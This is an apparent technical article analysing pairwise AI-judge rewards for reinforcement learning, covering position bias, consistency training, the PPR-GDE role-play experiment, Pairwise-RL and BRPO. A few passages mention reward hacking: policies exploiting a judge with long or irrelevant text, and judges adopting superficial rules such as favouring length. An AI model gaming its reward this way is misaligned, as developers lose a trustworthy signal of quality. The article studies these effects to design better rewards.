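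When Claude Sonnet 4 judged in both orders, switching from the short prompt to the longer one cut ties from 32.8% to 12.5% of its final verdicts and raised its agreement with people from 58.8% to 69.5%. The rise in agreement matters because a judge can avoid ties without judging well, for example by always picking the longer response. Step-by-step reasoning in a single order raised Claude's agreement to 65.2% on MT-Bench and 87.0% on LLMBar, so much of the benefit came from the prompt and required no second call. The prompt did not help in every case, as Llama's result on LLMBar shows.

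### Training a judge to ignore order

If the judge's verdict did not depend on order, one call would be enough. Developers who train their own judge can try to reduce this dependence by randomising the order of the responses in its training data, so that favouring one slot brings no advantage.

Xu and colleagues trained Rubric-ARM this way and tested it and an existing judge, RRM-7B, on six sets of pairs, first in the original order and then with every pair reversed. On PPE-IFEval, which tests whether responses follow exact instructions, RRM-7B's accuracy was 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other, a difference of 46.2 points. Rubric-ARM's accuracy on the same pairs changed by 1.0 point. Averaged over the six sets, the change was 22.1 points for RRM-7B and 1.3 for Rubric-ARM.

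These differences do not measure the full slot preference. If the better response comes first in a share f of the pairs, reversing them all changes accuracy by

(2f − 1) × (accuracy when the better response is first − accuracy when it is second)

If the better response comes first in half the pairs (f = ½), even a judge that always picks the first response scores 50% in both orders, so its accuracy doesn't change when the order is swapped. A small change is therefore weak evidence that a judge is free of position bias, unless another judge shows a large change on the same pairs, as RRM-7B did on PPE-IFEval. RRM-7B's two accuracies there average about 53%, barely better than guessing, so judging in both orders would have left little useful signal.

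Xu and colleagues credit the random order with much of Rubric-ARM's stability, but they did not train a version without it. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge that also writes a rubric first but learned only by imitation, already had an average change of just 2.5 points. Written criteria may therefore explain more of the improvement than the random order does. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) similarly claims that explicit criteria help judges of generated images by reducing a position bias that labelling the positions or asking for reasoning does not remove. Its training method relies on this reduction and judges each pair of images in a single call.

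Training a judge for accuracy on randomly ordered pairs does not discourage it from favoring one position when it cannot tell which response is better, which is when position bias matters most. On these pairs, always picking the first response is correct half the time, the same as any other way of guessing.

Whitehouse and colleagues took a more direct approach in *J1* (2025), which trains a judge with a reward for giving consistent verdicts in both orders. Xu, Zuo and colleagues similarly penalise asymmetry in the loss used to train their pairwise judge. Suppose a judge earns a reward of 1 only if it picks the correct response in both orders. If verdicts in the two orders are independent, a judge that is right 90% of the time in one order and 50% in the other earns 0.45 on average, while one that is right 70% of the time in both earns 0.49, although the two would earn the same reward for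 ordinary accuracy.

This approach could also hide errors. When a judge cannot tell which response is better, always picking the first one never earns the reward, because that choice is wrong in one of the two orders. Guessing independently in each order earns it a quarter of the time, and always picking the longer response earns it half the time if length is unrelated to quality on those pairs. The reward therefore encourages any rule that picks the same winner in both orders, including a superficial one. If training replaced a preference for one position with a preference for length, the judge would look more reliable in a consistency test but would have a bias that swapping the order cannot remove.

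In practice too, a consistent judge can still disagree with human preferences. Rubric-ARM was stable, but it agreed with the human preference on only 63.2% of the pairs in WritingPreferenceBench and 55.2% of the role-playing pairs.

### Estimating the bias statistically

*DIAL* shows that developers can sometimes correct for order without judging any pair twice. It gives each item a score s and each judge a single slot preference b, and fits them all at once. Suppose a judge compares three responses once each, always with the lower-numbered one first. The log-odds are

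s₁ − s₂ + b, s₂ − s₃ + b, and s₁ − s₃ + b.

Adding the first two and subtracting the third cancels every score and leaves b. Gondara and colleagues' tournament had this structure, so its data were enough to estimate the slot preference, although the schedule was unbalanced.

The method fails when the comparisons contain no such loop. If every response is compared with the same reference, which always comes second, the log-odds are s_i − s_ref + b. Raising both b and s_ref by 1 leaves them unchanged, so a preference for the first slot cannot be distinguished from a weak reference. The method can also fail when there are loops. If responses from one model always come first and those from another always come second, the slot preference cancels around every loop along with the scores. In principle, showing even one pair in both orders is enough to identify the slot preference in these cases,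 but a reliable estimate needs many more such pairs.

To test the method, the researchers collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three sets of human comparisons, with each pair shown in both orders. They then limited the data to five judges known to be sensitive to order, with only 5% of the pairs swapped. Predictions of human preferences became much worse when the fitted model ignored order, but stayed stable when it included b, even after the researchers added eight simulated judges that responded only to position.

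In these experiments, the items were 5 to 20 language models, each with many responses, so the data for every score kept accumulating. In reinforcement learning, each prompt produces a new group of responses, and only b carries over. Estimating b from earlier groups could halve the number of calls if it stayed constant. But most of the judges that Brocai and Becker tested favoured one slot on reading excerpts and the other on essays, so a value of b estimated from one kind of prompt may be wrong for another. It may also become inaccurate as the policy's writing changes. Judging a sample of recent pairs in both orders would reveal such changes with fewer calls than judging every pair twice.

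## Rewards from pairs within a group: an experiment in role-playing

A verdict gives only a winner, but the optimiser needs a number for every response in the group. Comparing the group's responses with each other takes the least computation. Cao and colleagues at China Telecom used this approach in PPR-GDE (Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-based Diversity Enhancement), published in May 2026. They trained three small models to play characters, and added a second reward for responses that differ from the others.

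### How the method computes a reward

For each user message, the policy writes eight responses. The software splits them at random into four pairs and sends each pair to the judge twice, reversing the order the second time. If the same response wins both times, it wins the pair. If the two verdicts conflict, the software treats the pair as a tie and leaves both responses out of the update. The remaining responses get these rewards:

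winner: r_i = γ × (L_min / L_i) + λD_i

loser: r_i = −γ + λD_i

Here γ is the size of a win or a loss, L_i is the length of response i, and L_min is the length of the shortest winner in the group. D_i is the diversity reward and λ is its weight. The software then normalises the rewards of the remaining responses as in standard GRPO.

Suppose one of the four pairs ties and the winners of the other three have 100, 150 and 200 words. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, the results are:

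| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Winner with 100 words | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Winner with 150 words | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Winner with 200 words | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Each of the three losers | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Both responses in the tied pair | none | none |

The value of γ makes no difference here, because the normalisation removes the scale of the rewards. When λ is above zero, only the ratio of λ to γ matters.

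With λ = 0, the length factor can reduce a long winner's advantage, but the advantage always stays positive. Each winner's reward is above zero and at most γ, and each loser's is exactly −γ, so the average reward can't exceed zero and every winner's reward is above the average.

Leaving out the ties also stops GRPO's normalisation from magnifying a single verdict in a group that is otherwise tied. If three of the four pairs tied and the software kept the six tied responses with a reward of zero, the only winner and loser would get advantages of +2 and −2. Without the tied responses, they get +1 and −1, although that one verdict still determines the whole update.

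### Why the length factor does not stop responses from growing

The length factor compares each winner's length only with that of the shortest winner in the same group, so if every response doubles in length, all the rewards stay the same. The factor doesn't affect losers, so a long losing response gets the same reward as a short one.

The length penalty can also fail to protect short responses within a group. Suppose four responses have 100 words and four have 200, and the judge has no preference between responses of equal length. If ties are rare, the long responses receive a higher average reward when the judge prefers them in more than about 62% of comparisons with short ones. Once the policy stops producing short responses, the 200-word responses are no longer penalized.

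*CPO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method for training role-playing models at Alibaba, uses a fixed limit instead. A response has no penalty until it nears the maximum length, and then the penalty grows with every extra word. With a maximum of 500 words and a buffer of 100, a 450-word response loses 0.1 points and a 501-word response loses a full point. This stops the whole group from drifting past the limit together, but somebody has to decide how long a character's reply should be.

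PPR-GDE caps each response at 512 tokens, and its judge's instructions call for concise answers, but its published responses are still long. The Li Bai reply with the raised cup has about seven times as many characters as the GRPO baseline's one-line reply. Cao and colleagues selected these examples, so they don't establish the average length, but they do show that very long responses can still win with the length factor in place.

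### The diversity reward

To compute D_i, Cao and colleagues first used a small model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, to convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The diversity reward is the distance between a response's embedding and the mean embedding of its subgroup, so unusual responses get higher rewards.

As a toy example with two-dimensional embeddings, suppose three responses lie at (1, 0) and one lies at (0, 1). Their mean is (0.75, 0.25). The straight-line distance from the mean is 0.35 for each of the three similar responses and 1.06 for the unusual one, so the unusual one receives three times the reward.

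Now suppose two responses lie at (1, 0) and two at (0, 1). All four earn a substantial bonus because they are 0.71 from the mean, even though each has an exact duplicate. The reward therefore encourages spread around the average, which is slightly different from encouraging every response to be new.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* uses a measure that handles duplicates more directly. A trained classifier identifies which responses mean the same thing, and each response's diversity is the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes use the same pun on "bug", those two each score 2/3 and the other two each score 1.

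### What a random opponent does to the reward

The pair reward depends on the opponent as well as on the response. Suppose the judge ranks eight responses without error, and the random draw pairs first with second, third with fourth, fifth with sixth, and seventh with eighth. Training then discourages the second-best response and encourages the second-worst. If all responses have equal lengths and there is no diversity reward, the advantages of these two are −1 and +1 respectively.

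Such errors cancel on average because every other response in the group is equally likely to be the opponent. Let w_i be the average probability that response i beats another member of its group. Without ties or the length factor, its expected reward is

E[r_i] = γw_i − γ(1 − w_i) = γ(2w_i − 1)

With γ = 1, the second-best response beats six of its seven possible opponents, so its average reward is 0.71. The fourth-best averages 0.14 and the seventh-best −0.71. With ties, a response's expected reward is γ times the difference between its average probability of winning in both orders and its average probability of losing in both.

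The rewards are right on average, but each one is noisy. Even with a perfect judge, only 43% of their variance reflects a response's rank, and the rest comes from the draw. The policy never writes exactly the same group again, so the noise has to cancel across thousands of prompts. This can work because the features that tend to win in one group also tend to win in others.

In return, random pairing requires fewer judge calls. Judging four pairs in both orders takes eight calls, compared with 56 for every pair in both orders. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that the number of calls to a pairwise judge grows with the square of the group size. With random pairing, it grows only in proportion to the group size. A developer could use random pairing on seven times as many groups with the same number of judge calls, though the policy would have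 to write seven times as many responses.

### The theory behind in-group comparison

Rewarding a response for beating others from the same policy predates PPR-GDE. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) sample several attempts from the policy, compare every pair, and use each attempt's win rate as its reward. *REBEL* (2024) expresses the language-model version of this reward as the expected preference for a response over a fresh sample from the current policy. A PPR-GDE verdict is a noisy estimate of that expected preference, based on a single opponent.

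Swamy and colleagues wanted a method that works even when no set of scores can explain raters' preferences. Suppose a majority of raters prefer a to c, another majority prefer c to d, and a third majority prefer d to a. A scoring model would need r(a) > r(c) > r(d) > r(a), which is impossible. The researchers instead look for social choice theory's minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, it picks each option a third of the time.

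They prove that a policy can approach such a solution by competing with itself, so training does not need a second model as an opponent. However, their experiments used simulated control tasks, and the proof does not cover PPR-GDE's length factor, diversity reward or normalisation.

They also argue that win rates can protect diversity. If half of all raters prefer one of two options and half prefer the other, a reward model may score one slightly higher by accident, and training on that score may eliminate the other. Both options would have a win rate of 50%. But this only works if the verdicts reflect the division among raters. If a single AI judge always prefers the same option, that option's win rate is 100%, and training favours it alone.

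### The claim to need no scalar rewards

Cao and colleagues' claim to need no scalar rewards is true only of the judge. This is useful because nobody has to collect human comparisons to train a reward model or teach the judge what a score of 4 means. But r_i is a scalar reward, and the developer still decides in the reward formula how much reward a 200-word winner should get compared with a 100-word one, and how much distance from the mean embedding should count relative to a win.

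### Training and evaluation

Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-0.6B. They used 11,895 prompts for training, 512 for validation and 512 for testing. Training ran for 400 steps, which is slightly more than one pass through the training set and required about 102,000 judge calls if the judge saw every pair twice.

The baselines were the untrained models and versions trained with PPO and ordinary GRPO. For both algorithms, a judge scored each response from 0 to 5. Only the scoring prompt bans self-praise and attempts to influence the judge, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of comparing responses in pairs instead of scoring them individually.

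To measure role-playing ability, an AI judge gave separate scores from 0 to 5 on three measures:

- CUS measures whether the response matches the character's style of speech.
- RAW measures whether the content is factually sound or otherwise reasonable, ignoring style.
- SPE measures whether the response reflects what the character knows and remembers. The prompt asks for higher scores when a response covers more of this knowledge.

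The names come from *RoleLLM* (2023), which used them for three sets of reference answers. RoleLLM measured how much a response's wording overlapped with those references, so its figures are not comparable with those of Cao and colleagues.

For multi-turn conversations, Cao and colleagues used three measures from CharacterEval, a Chinese role-playing benchmark: how much of the character's knowledge a response reveals, how accurate that knowledge is, and how well the wording fits the persona. A trained scalar reward model, BaichuanCharRM, scored responses on each measure from 1 to 5. All the evidence for the method therefore comes from judges that give scores, although the method avoids scalar judges.

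### Results for role-playing quality

The table shows the main results. "Clusters" is the average number of groups an algorithm found when it sorted responses by their embeddings.

| Model | Training | CUS | RAW | SPE | Role-playing average | Multi-turn average | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | none | 4.04 | 3.11 | 4.20 | 3.78 | 2.65 | 3.28 |
| 3B | PPO | 4.71 | 2.74 | 4.72 | 4.06 | 2.84 | 1.54 |
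| 3B | GRPO | 4.88 | 2.51 | 4.79 | 4.06 | 2.85 | 1.98 |
| 3B | PPR-GDE | 4.99 | 2.60 | 4.93 | 4.17 | 2.87 | 2.27 |
| 1.5B | none | 3.21 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 2.44 | 4.08 |
| 1.5B | PPO | 4.77 | 2.16 | 4.63 | 3.85 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 4.81 | 2.44 | 4.66 | 3.97 | 2.70 | 2.39 |
| 1.5B | PPR-GDE | 4.94 | 2.82 | 4.86 | 4.21 | 2.86 | 3.02 |
| 0.6B | none | 3.38 | 1.79 | 3.35 | 2.84 | 2.51 | 3.53 |
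| 0.6B | PPO | 4.83 | 2.62 | 4.79 | 4.08 | 2.66 | 1.60 |
| 0.6B | GRPO | 4.80 | 2.99 | 4.66 | 4.15 | 2.65 | 1.39 |
| 0.6B | PPR-GDE | 4.97 | 2.25 | 4.94 | 4.05 | 2.83 | 2.04 |

PPR-GDE had the highest CUS and SPE scores on all three models, beating GRPO by 0.11 to 0.17 points on CUS and 0.14 to 0.28 on SPE. Both scores were close to their maximum of 5, which leaves little room to tell good policies apart. If every response on the 3B model scored either 4 or 5 for style, GRPO's average of 4.88 would mean that 12% of its responses scored 4, compared with 1% for PPR-GDE, which averaged 4.99.

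On the 0.6B model, GRPO averaged 4.15 in role-playing and PPR-GDE averaged 4.05. PPR-GDE scored higher on CUS and SPE but 0.74 points lower on RAW, which outweighed both gains. Its responses sounded more like the character but made less sense as answers.

Cao and colleagues describe lower RAW scores as a trade-off for stronger role-playing and more varied expression, but the table only partly supports this. RAW fell on the two larger models and rose on the smallest under every training method, including PPO and GRPO, which had no diversity reward. PPR-GDE also scored higher on RAW than GRPO did on both larger models. Training for role-play may well reduce general answer quality in models that start out reasonably good, but something other than the diversity reward must cause much of the loss.

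The multi-turn results are more encouraging because their scores are not near the maximum. PPR-GDE's average exceeded GRPO's by only 0.02 points on the 3B model, but by 0.16 and 0.18 on the smaller ones. The gain was most consistent for persona, at 0.14, 0.14 and 0.40 points from the largest model to the smallest. Knowledge accuracy did not always improve. On the 3B model, it was 2.94 with PPR-GDE, 3.05 with GRPO and 3.10 with PPO.

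### The claim of 30% more clusters

Cao and colleagues report that PPR-GDE produced 30% more clusters than GRPO on average. The increase was 15% on the 3B model, 26% on the 1.5B model and 47% on the 0.6B model. These average 29%, close to the reported figure, but the smallest model accounts for about half of that average.

GRPO was unusually repetitive on that model. Its Distinct-2 score, the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, was 0.20, compared with 0.47 for PPO and 0.50 for PPR-GDE. On the two larger models, PPR-GDE produced a wider range of meanings than GRPO but repeated more of its wording. Its Distinct-2 score was 0.61 against GRPO's 0.64 on the 3B model, and 0.55 against 0.63 on the 1.5B model.

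The paper's overall diversity score hides this difference. It averages Distinct-2, the mean distance to the nearest other response, and the number of clusters. The first two are below 1 and the third is usually between 1 and 4, so the average mostly reflects the number of clusters.

PPR-GDE produced 26% to 42% fewer clusters than the untrained models. Preference training usually narrows a model's output, and here the diversity reward limited the loss but didn't prevent it.

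One published example illustrates the additional variety. The models had to play an emperor and say which behaviour society considers immoral. GRPO's three responses are single lines that all begin with embezzling public property and deceiving one's relatives. PPR-GDE's responses are long speeches with different structures. One lists five vices, another blames a lack of respect for people and the law, and the third mostly denounces deception.

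The speeches are more varied but not better in every way. In the first, the speaker says that three of the five vices matter most but doesn't identify them. The second repeats, word for word, two sentences about people who envy others' profits. Longer responses also have more room to differ from one another, so part of the gain in clusters may come from length.

### What the ablation compares

Cao and colleagues ran ablations on the 3B model to find out what the pairwise and diversity rewards contribute. One variant replaced the pairwise reward with a scalar one, and another removed the diversity reward. The table also includes the ordinary GRPO baseline for comparison.

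| Version | Quality reward | Diversity reward | CUS | RAW | SPE | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pairwise reward | scores | yes | 4.22 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 7.67 |
| GRPO | scores | no | 4.88 | 2.51 | 4.79 | 1.98 |
| Without diversity reward | pairs | no | 4.97 | 2.81 | 4.90 | 1.84 |
| PPR-GDE | pairs | yes | 4.99 | 2.60 | 4.93 | 2.27 |

Cao and colleagues conclude from the first row that the pairwise reward is critical for role-playing quality. Without it, CUS fell by 0.77 points and SPE by 0.61. But that variant kept the diversity reward, which dominated. It produced more than twice as many clusters as the untrained model, while its style score was only slightly higher. GRPO also used scores, but without the diversity reward, and reached 4.88. The collapse therefore comes from combining this scalar reward with this diversity reward, and does not show that scores alone work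 badly.

GRPO's normalisation offers a likely explanation. Suppose all eight responses get a score of 5. The diversity reward then supplies the only differences within the group, and

A_i = (λD_i − mean of λD) / (standard deviation of λD) = (D_i − mean of D) / (standard deviation of D)

The weight λ cancels, so even a tiny weight has full effect. If one response is 0.16 from the mean embedding and the other seven are 0.10 from it, the first gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. With pairwise rewards, the wins and losses remain. If all eight responses have the same length and none tie, with γ = λ = 1, the unusual response gets an advantage of 1.04 for winning its pair, while the other winners get 0.98. The diversity reward has little effect here because half the responses must lose under the pairwise reward.

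This protection is useful, but a developer can get it in other ways. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a scalar reward model. They tried adding a diversity reward after putting both rewards on the same scale, and also tried multiplying the two:

| Reward | Win rate on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Distinct responses on NoveltyBench |
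|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Quality plus diversity | 53.2% | 5.23 |
| Quality times diversity | 55.2% | 5.49 |

AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness with an AI judge, and NoveltyBench counts the different answers a model gives to the same prompt. Both combinations improved quality and diversity, so scalar rewards can work with a diversity reward if the developer controls their relative sizes. The two combined runs also skipped the division by the standard deviation. When the researchers restored this step for the multiplied reward, the number of distinct responses fell from 5.49 to 3.35.

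*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives a response a diversity reward only if its quality score passes a threshold for that prompt. Without the threshold, the policy could raise its reward with irrelevant, malformed or needlessly long text. Multiplying quality by diversity also discourages such text, since diversity then adds little to a response whose quality score is close to zero, but the protection is weaker. In PPR-GDE, a strange response that loses its pairwise comparison still gets the diversity bonus, though the loss normally outweighs it.

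Cao and colleagues also tested values of λ from 0 to 1. The number of clusters rose steadily, and the style score barely changed. However, the style score started at 4.97 out of 5, which left little room to detect a benefit, and other aspects of quality can fall without affecting it. In the ablation, adding the diversity reward lowered RAW from 2.81 to 2.60. The version without that reward had the highest role-playing average of all, 4.23 compared with 4.17 for the full method.

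### What the pairwise reward contributes

The fairer test of the pairwise reward is to compare GRPO with PPR-GDE minus its diversity reward, so that neither method rewards diversity. CUS rose from 4.88 to 4.97, SPE from 4.79 to 4.90 and RAW from 2.51 to 2.81, while the number of clusters fell from 1.98 to 1.84. The pairwise reward thus seems to have improved quality modestly, with the largest gain on the measure that excludes the character's style, but it did not preserve diversity.

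If the style scores cover all 512 test prompts, a gap of 0.09 is probably too large to come from the choice of prompts alone, but a second training run with a different random seed might change it. The comparison also covers only one model and changes several things at once. The pairwise version shows the judge two responses, asks twice, discards uncertain pairs, favours short winners and gives every decided group a mixture of wins and losses. Any of these could have produced the gain. For example, when most scores are 5, many groups give GRPO little training signal, while the pairwise method still finds winners.

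The ablation also doesn't include a run in which the judge saw each pair only once, so the contribution of the second order is unknown. Since the pairing is random, the software could show the two responses in random order. A preference for one slot would then add noise without systematically favouring any response. Unless the judge is strongly biased, two calls in random order are nearly as precise as one call in each order, and using the second call on a different opponent would also make the reward depend less on which opponent a response happened to get. It is therefore unclear whether swapping is the best use of the extra call.

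Ye and colleagues provide the closest comparison from another research team. They also trained role-playing models with GRPO, but their judge scored all the responses in a group together. On the full CharacterEval benchmark, their method beat ordinary GRPO by 0.06 points on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.01 on a 14-billion-parameter one and 0.04 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On the Llama model, the improvement only brought the score back to 3.20, its level before reinforcement learning.

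They also asked three graduate students to compare conversations from the 7-billion-parameter models, using 50 scenarios of 15 turns for each pair of models. The students preferred the new method to GRPO more often than the reverse, but by a smaller margin than the AI judge did. Agreement among the students was moderate (kappa = 0.473). Cao and colleagues leave human assessment to future work.

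## Rewards from comparison with a reference response

In PPR-GDE, a good response can lose because the random draw pairs it with a better one. Comparing every response in the group with the same reference response avoids this. If the judge makes no errors, a response wins exactly when it is better than the reference, so a worse response never earns a higher reward than a better one. As with random pairing, the number of judge calls grows only in proportion to the size of the group. Judging eight responses takes eight calls with one presentation order, or 16 with both.

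A single verdict only divides the group into responses that beat the reference and those that did not, so the best and fourth-best responses may get the same reward. A judge that outputs probabilities can separate them, as long as those probabilities are not all close to 0 or 1.

### Position bias with a shared opponent

Suppose the judge's preference for the first slot, b, is 1 in log-odds, and the software judges each pair only once. The table shows how often three responses beat the reference, where d is the judge's preference for the response's content.

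| d | No position bias | Response always first | Order chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 50% | 50% if first, 12% if second |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 73% if first, 27% if second |
| +1 | 73% | 88% | 88% if first, 50% if second |

When the policy's response always comes first, the bias raises all three win rates but preserves the correct ranking. GRPO then removes most of the shift by subtracting the group's mean reward. When the presentation order is random, the bias differs between members of the same group and acts as noise. For example, the middle-ranked response can come first and win 73% of the time, while the best one comes second and wins only 50%.

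So if a developer can make only one call per response, keeping the reference in one slot is better than randomising its position. If the software ignores the slot when it computes the reward, and the response is as good as the reference, a verdict from a fixed slot carries about 27% more information about d than one from a randomised slot when b = 1, and more than five times as much when b = 3.

This advice depends on the slot preference being similar for every response in the group. A very strong preference also pushes all the win rates towards 0 or 100%, as in the earlier example with Claude Haiku 4.5's bias, leaving only tiny differences between them. And a developer who tracks progress by the win rate against the reference would see 73% for a policy that is only as good as the reference. Judging in both orders solves this last problem but takes twice as many judgments.

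### Pairwise-RL

Xu and colleagues at ByteDance developed Pairwise-RL, which compares each response with a reference prepared before training and shows the judge the pair in both orders. The judge reads the prompt and the two responses, then answers yes or no to whether one is better than the other. The method uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of sampling an answer.

To reduce position bias, they put both orders of every training pair in the same batch and added a penalty for asymmetry. Let p(yes | y, y*) be the probability that the judge answers yes when asked whether response y is better than reference y*, and let p(no | y*, y) be the probability that it answers no to the reverse question. A consistent judge gives these the same value. The penalty is the average of

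[p(yes | y, y*) − p(no | y*, y)]²

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.04. Xu and colleagues multiplied it by only 0.1 before adding it to the ordinary loss, because they wanted to leave some difference between the positions. In this example it adds 0.004, while the ordinary loss for the two verdicts averages 0.37 if y is the better response. The penalty is therefore small, and most of the pressure towards consistency probably comes from training on both orders.

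During reinforcement learning, the reward is the mean of the same two probabilities:

r(y) = ½ [p(yes | y, y*) + p(no | y*, y)]

In the example, the reward is 0.7. If y and y* are the same text, the two questions are identical, so the probabilities of yes and no add up to 1 and the reward is exactly 0.5. This holds even if the judge favours a slot or tends to answer yes, because both biases raise one term and lower the other. Like any average over the two orders, the formula moves strong preferences closer to 50%.

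The pairwise judge was moderately more accurate than a pointwise model. On new pairs similar to its training data, it agreed with the human preference 68.3% of the time in one order, 68.4% in the other and 69.5% when the two were averaged, compared with 65.8% for the pointwise model. A single order therefore gave more than two-thirds of the gain. On less familiar prompts, the pairwise judge scored 74.4% in one order and 70.5% in the other, so training had not removed all dependence on order. Averaging the two orders gave 74.4%, no better than the stronger order alone, and the pointwise model scored 70.9%. On RewardBench, the two kinds of judge did about equally well.

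Xu and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter model with PPO, using either ordinary scores or the pairwise reward. The overall score on their internal tests was 50.9 with ordinary PPO and 52.3 with the pairwise version. Scores rose by 3.0 points on basic language tasks and 2.5 on long-text tasks, but fell by 0.4 on science and mathematics. Among public benchmarks, the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 52.1 to 55.1, and the IFEval score rose from 84.3 to 86.7. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 47.4 to 45.9.

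Most of these tests have checkable answers, and none covers fiction or role-play. They show that comparison with a reference can work as a reward in a large model, but give little evidence about whether it improves open-ended writing.

Besides changing the judge, the experiment adds a reference response and bounds the reward. A win probability levels off near 1, so a response that already beats its reference easily gains little by exploiting the judge further. Xu and colleagues credit this with reducing reward hacking. But a scalar model would have the same effect if the reward were σ(r(y) − r(y*)), and Xu and colleagues' main results do not include a policy trained that way. Some of the gain might therefore come from the reference and the bounded reward rather than from a judge that reads two responses together.

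The levelling-off would have less effect with GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences again. PPO has a different problem, because its value network has to predict a reward that depends on the reference. Including the reference in that network's input raised a smaller model's reasoning score from 36.8 to 39.5 and its coding score from 15.8 to 18.9.

### How good the reference should be

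Xu and colleagues did not pay people to write references. They sampled several responses to each prompt from the model as it was before reinforcement learning and had a pointwise model pick one. They tried eight versions of this procedure on the smaller model:

| Reference | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| One random response | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
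| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Choosing the reference from a larger pool of responses helped, up to a pool of 30. Xu and colleagues suspect that with larger pools, the pointwise model increasingly picked responses that it overrated. This is plausible, since a larger pool is more likely to contain such responses. But the drop from 41.7 to 41.2 is small, and scores on individual skills changed unevenly. Coding, for example, was best with one random response as the reference. The general advantage of selected references is therefore better supported than the exact peak at 30.

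Surprisingly, the worst of five responses made a better reference than a random one. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the worst response being more consistently poor across prompts. A random response may be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next, so a 60% chance of beating it indicates a different level of quality each time. The researchers also found that policies did worse when the references' win rates varied more across prompts.

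A reference can also be too good, like the stronger model's reports in *QUEST*, which beat the policy nearly every time. The best of 30 responses should be almost as hard to beat. If the selection and the judge were perfect, a new response from the same model would beat it only one time in 31. Xu and colleagues probably avoided this problem because their selection was imperfect and their rewards were probabilities, so a response with a 10% chance of winning still got a higher reward than one with a 3% chance.

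Hard verdicts work best when the policy and the reference are evenly matched, because groups whose verdicts all agree give GRPO no training signal. If each of eight responses has an independent 50% chance of winning, all eight verdicts agree in less than 1% of groups. This rises to 43% of groups at a 90% chance of winning and 78% at a 97% chance. A policy that improves against a fixed reference will eventually win this often. However, the win rate against a fixed reference shows whether the policy is improving, which comparisons within a group do not.

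### A reference drawn from the group

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) draw a new reference from every group of responses so that it doesn't become outdated. They had considered keeping the best response from an earlier group, but expected the policy to surpass it. They trained their models mainly on Chinese writing requests.

Jia and colleagues built their judge on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B-Base. It writes criteria for the request, analyses both responses and scores each from 0 to 10, and the response with the higher score wins. To create the training data, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 pairs of texts in both orders. Claude gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept 500 pairs on which Claude's judgments matched the human preference in both orders, and trained their model to imitate those judgments.

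Although these examples were balanced, the resulting judge favoured the second response. Jia and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the judge for correct verdicts, again on balanced pairs, which brought the share of verdicts for the first response close to 50%. That share still varied from batch to batch, so they weighted the updates. If the judge favours the first response in 60 cases out of 100 and the second in 40, a correct verdict for the first counts 40/50 = 0.8 times as much as usual, and one for the second counts 60/50 = 1.2 times. The weighting visibly reduced the variation, but a judge whose verdicts split evenly can still have position bias on individual pairs.

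Jia and colleagues introduced Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO) to train the writing policy. The policy writes 16 responses, the software picks one at random as the reference, and the judge compares the group with it. A response gets an advantage of +1 if it wins and −1 otherwise. If the judge votes more than once, the response has to win every vote to get +1. The software uses these numbers without subtracting the mean or dividing by the standard deviation.

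### Whether the advantages average zero

Jia and colleagues justify omitting the normalisation by stating that the advantages have an expected value of zero. This is correct if every comparison has a winner and the judge does not favour either slot. The reference and its opponent come from the same policy, so each is then equally likely to win, and the expected advantage is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

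But BRPO also gives −1 to responses that tie. Let q be the share of comparisons that are undecided, because the scores are equal or the votes disagree. Wins and losses then each make up (1 − q)/2 of the total, and the average advantage is

(1 − q)/2 − (1 − q)/2 − q = −q

If a fifth of the comparisons are undecided, the average is −0.2. If the software compares the reference with itself, the reference should score −1, because a text should not beat an identical copy. In a group of 16 with no other ties, this lowers the average by 0.06. Position bias can also shift the average. If the policy's responses always come first and the judge picks the first text 60% of the time, the average is +0.2. GRPO would subtract these shifts, but BRPO leaves them in the training signal.

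A constant shift has no effect on the average update, because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1 and can't all move in the same direction, but it does make individual updates noisier. The treatment of ties matters more, because some responses tie more often than others. If a tie counts as half a win, a response that wins 40% of its comparisons, ties 40% and loses 20% scores 0.60, while one that wins 45% and loses 55% scores 0.45. BRPO gives the second a higher average advantage, at −0.10 against −0.20. It therefore favours responses that win outright over ones that rarely lose. This may encourage variety, since a near-copy of the reference usually gets −1, but it also rewards taking risks.

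BRPO drops groups whose verdicts are too one-sided. With 16 responses, it keeps only groups with 4 to 12 wins. Suppose the judge makes no errors and the reference counts as a non-win. The reference is equally likely to hold any rank, so the filter keeps 9 groups in 16. The kept groups average eight wins, so the filter happens to restore the zero average in this ideal case.

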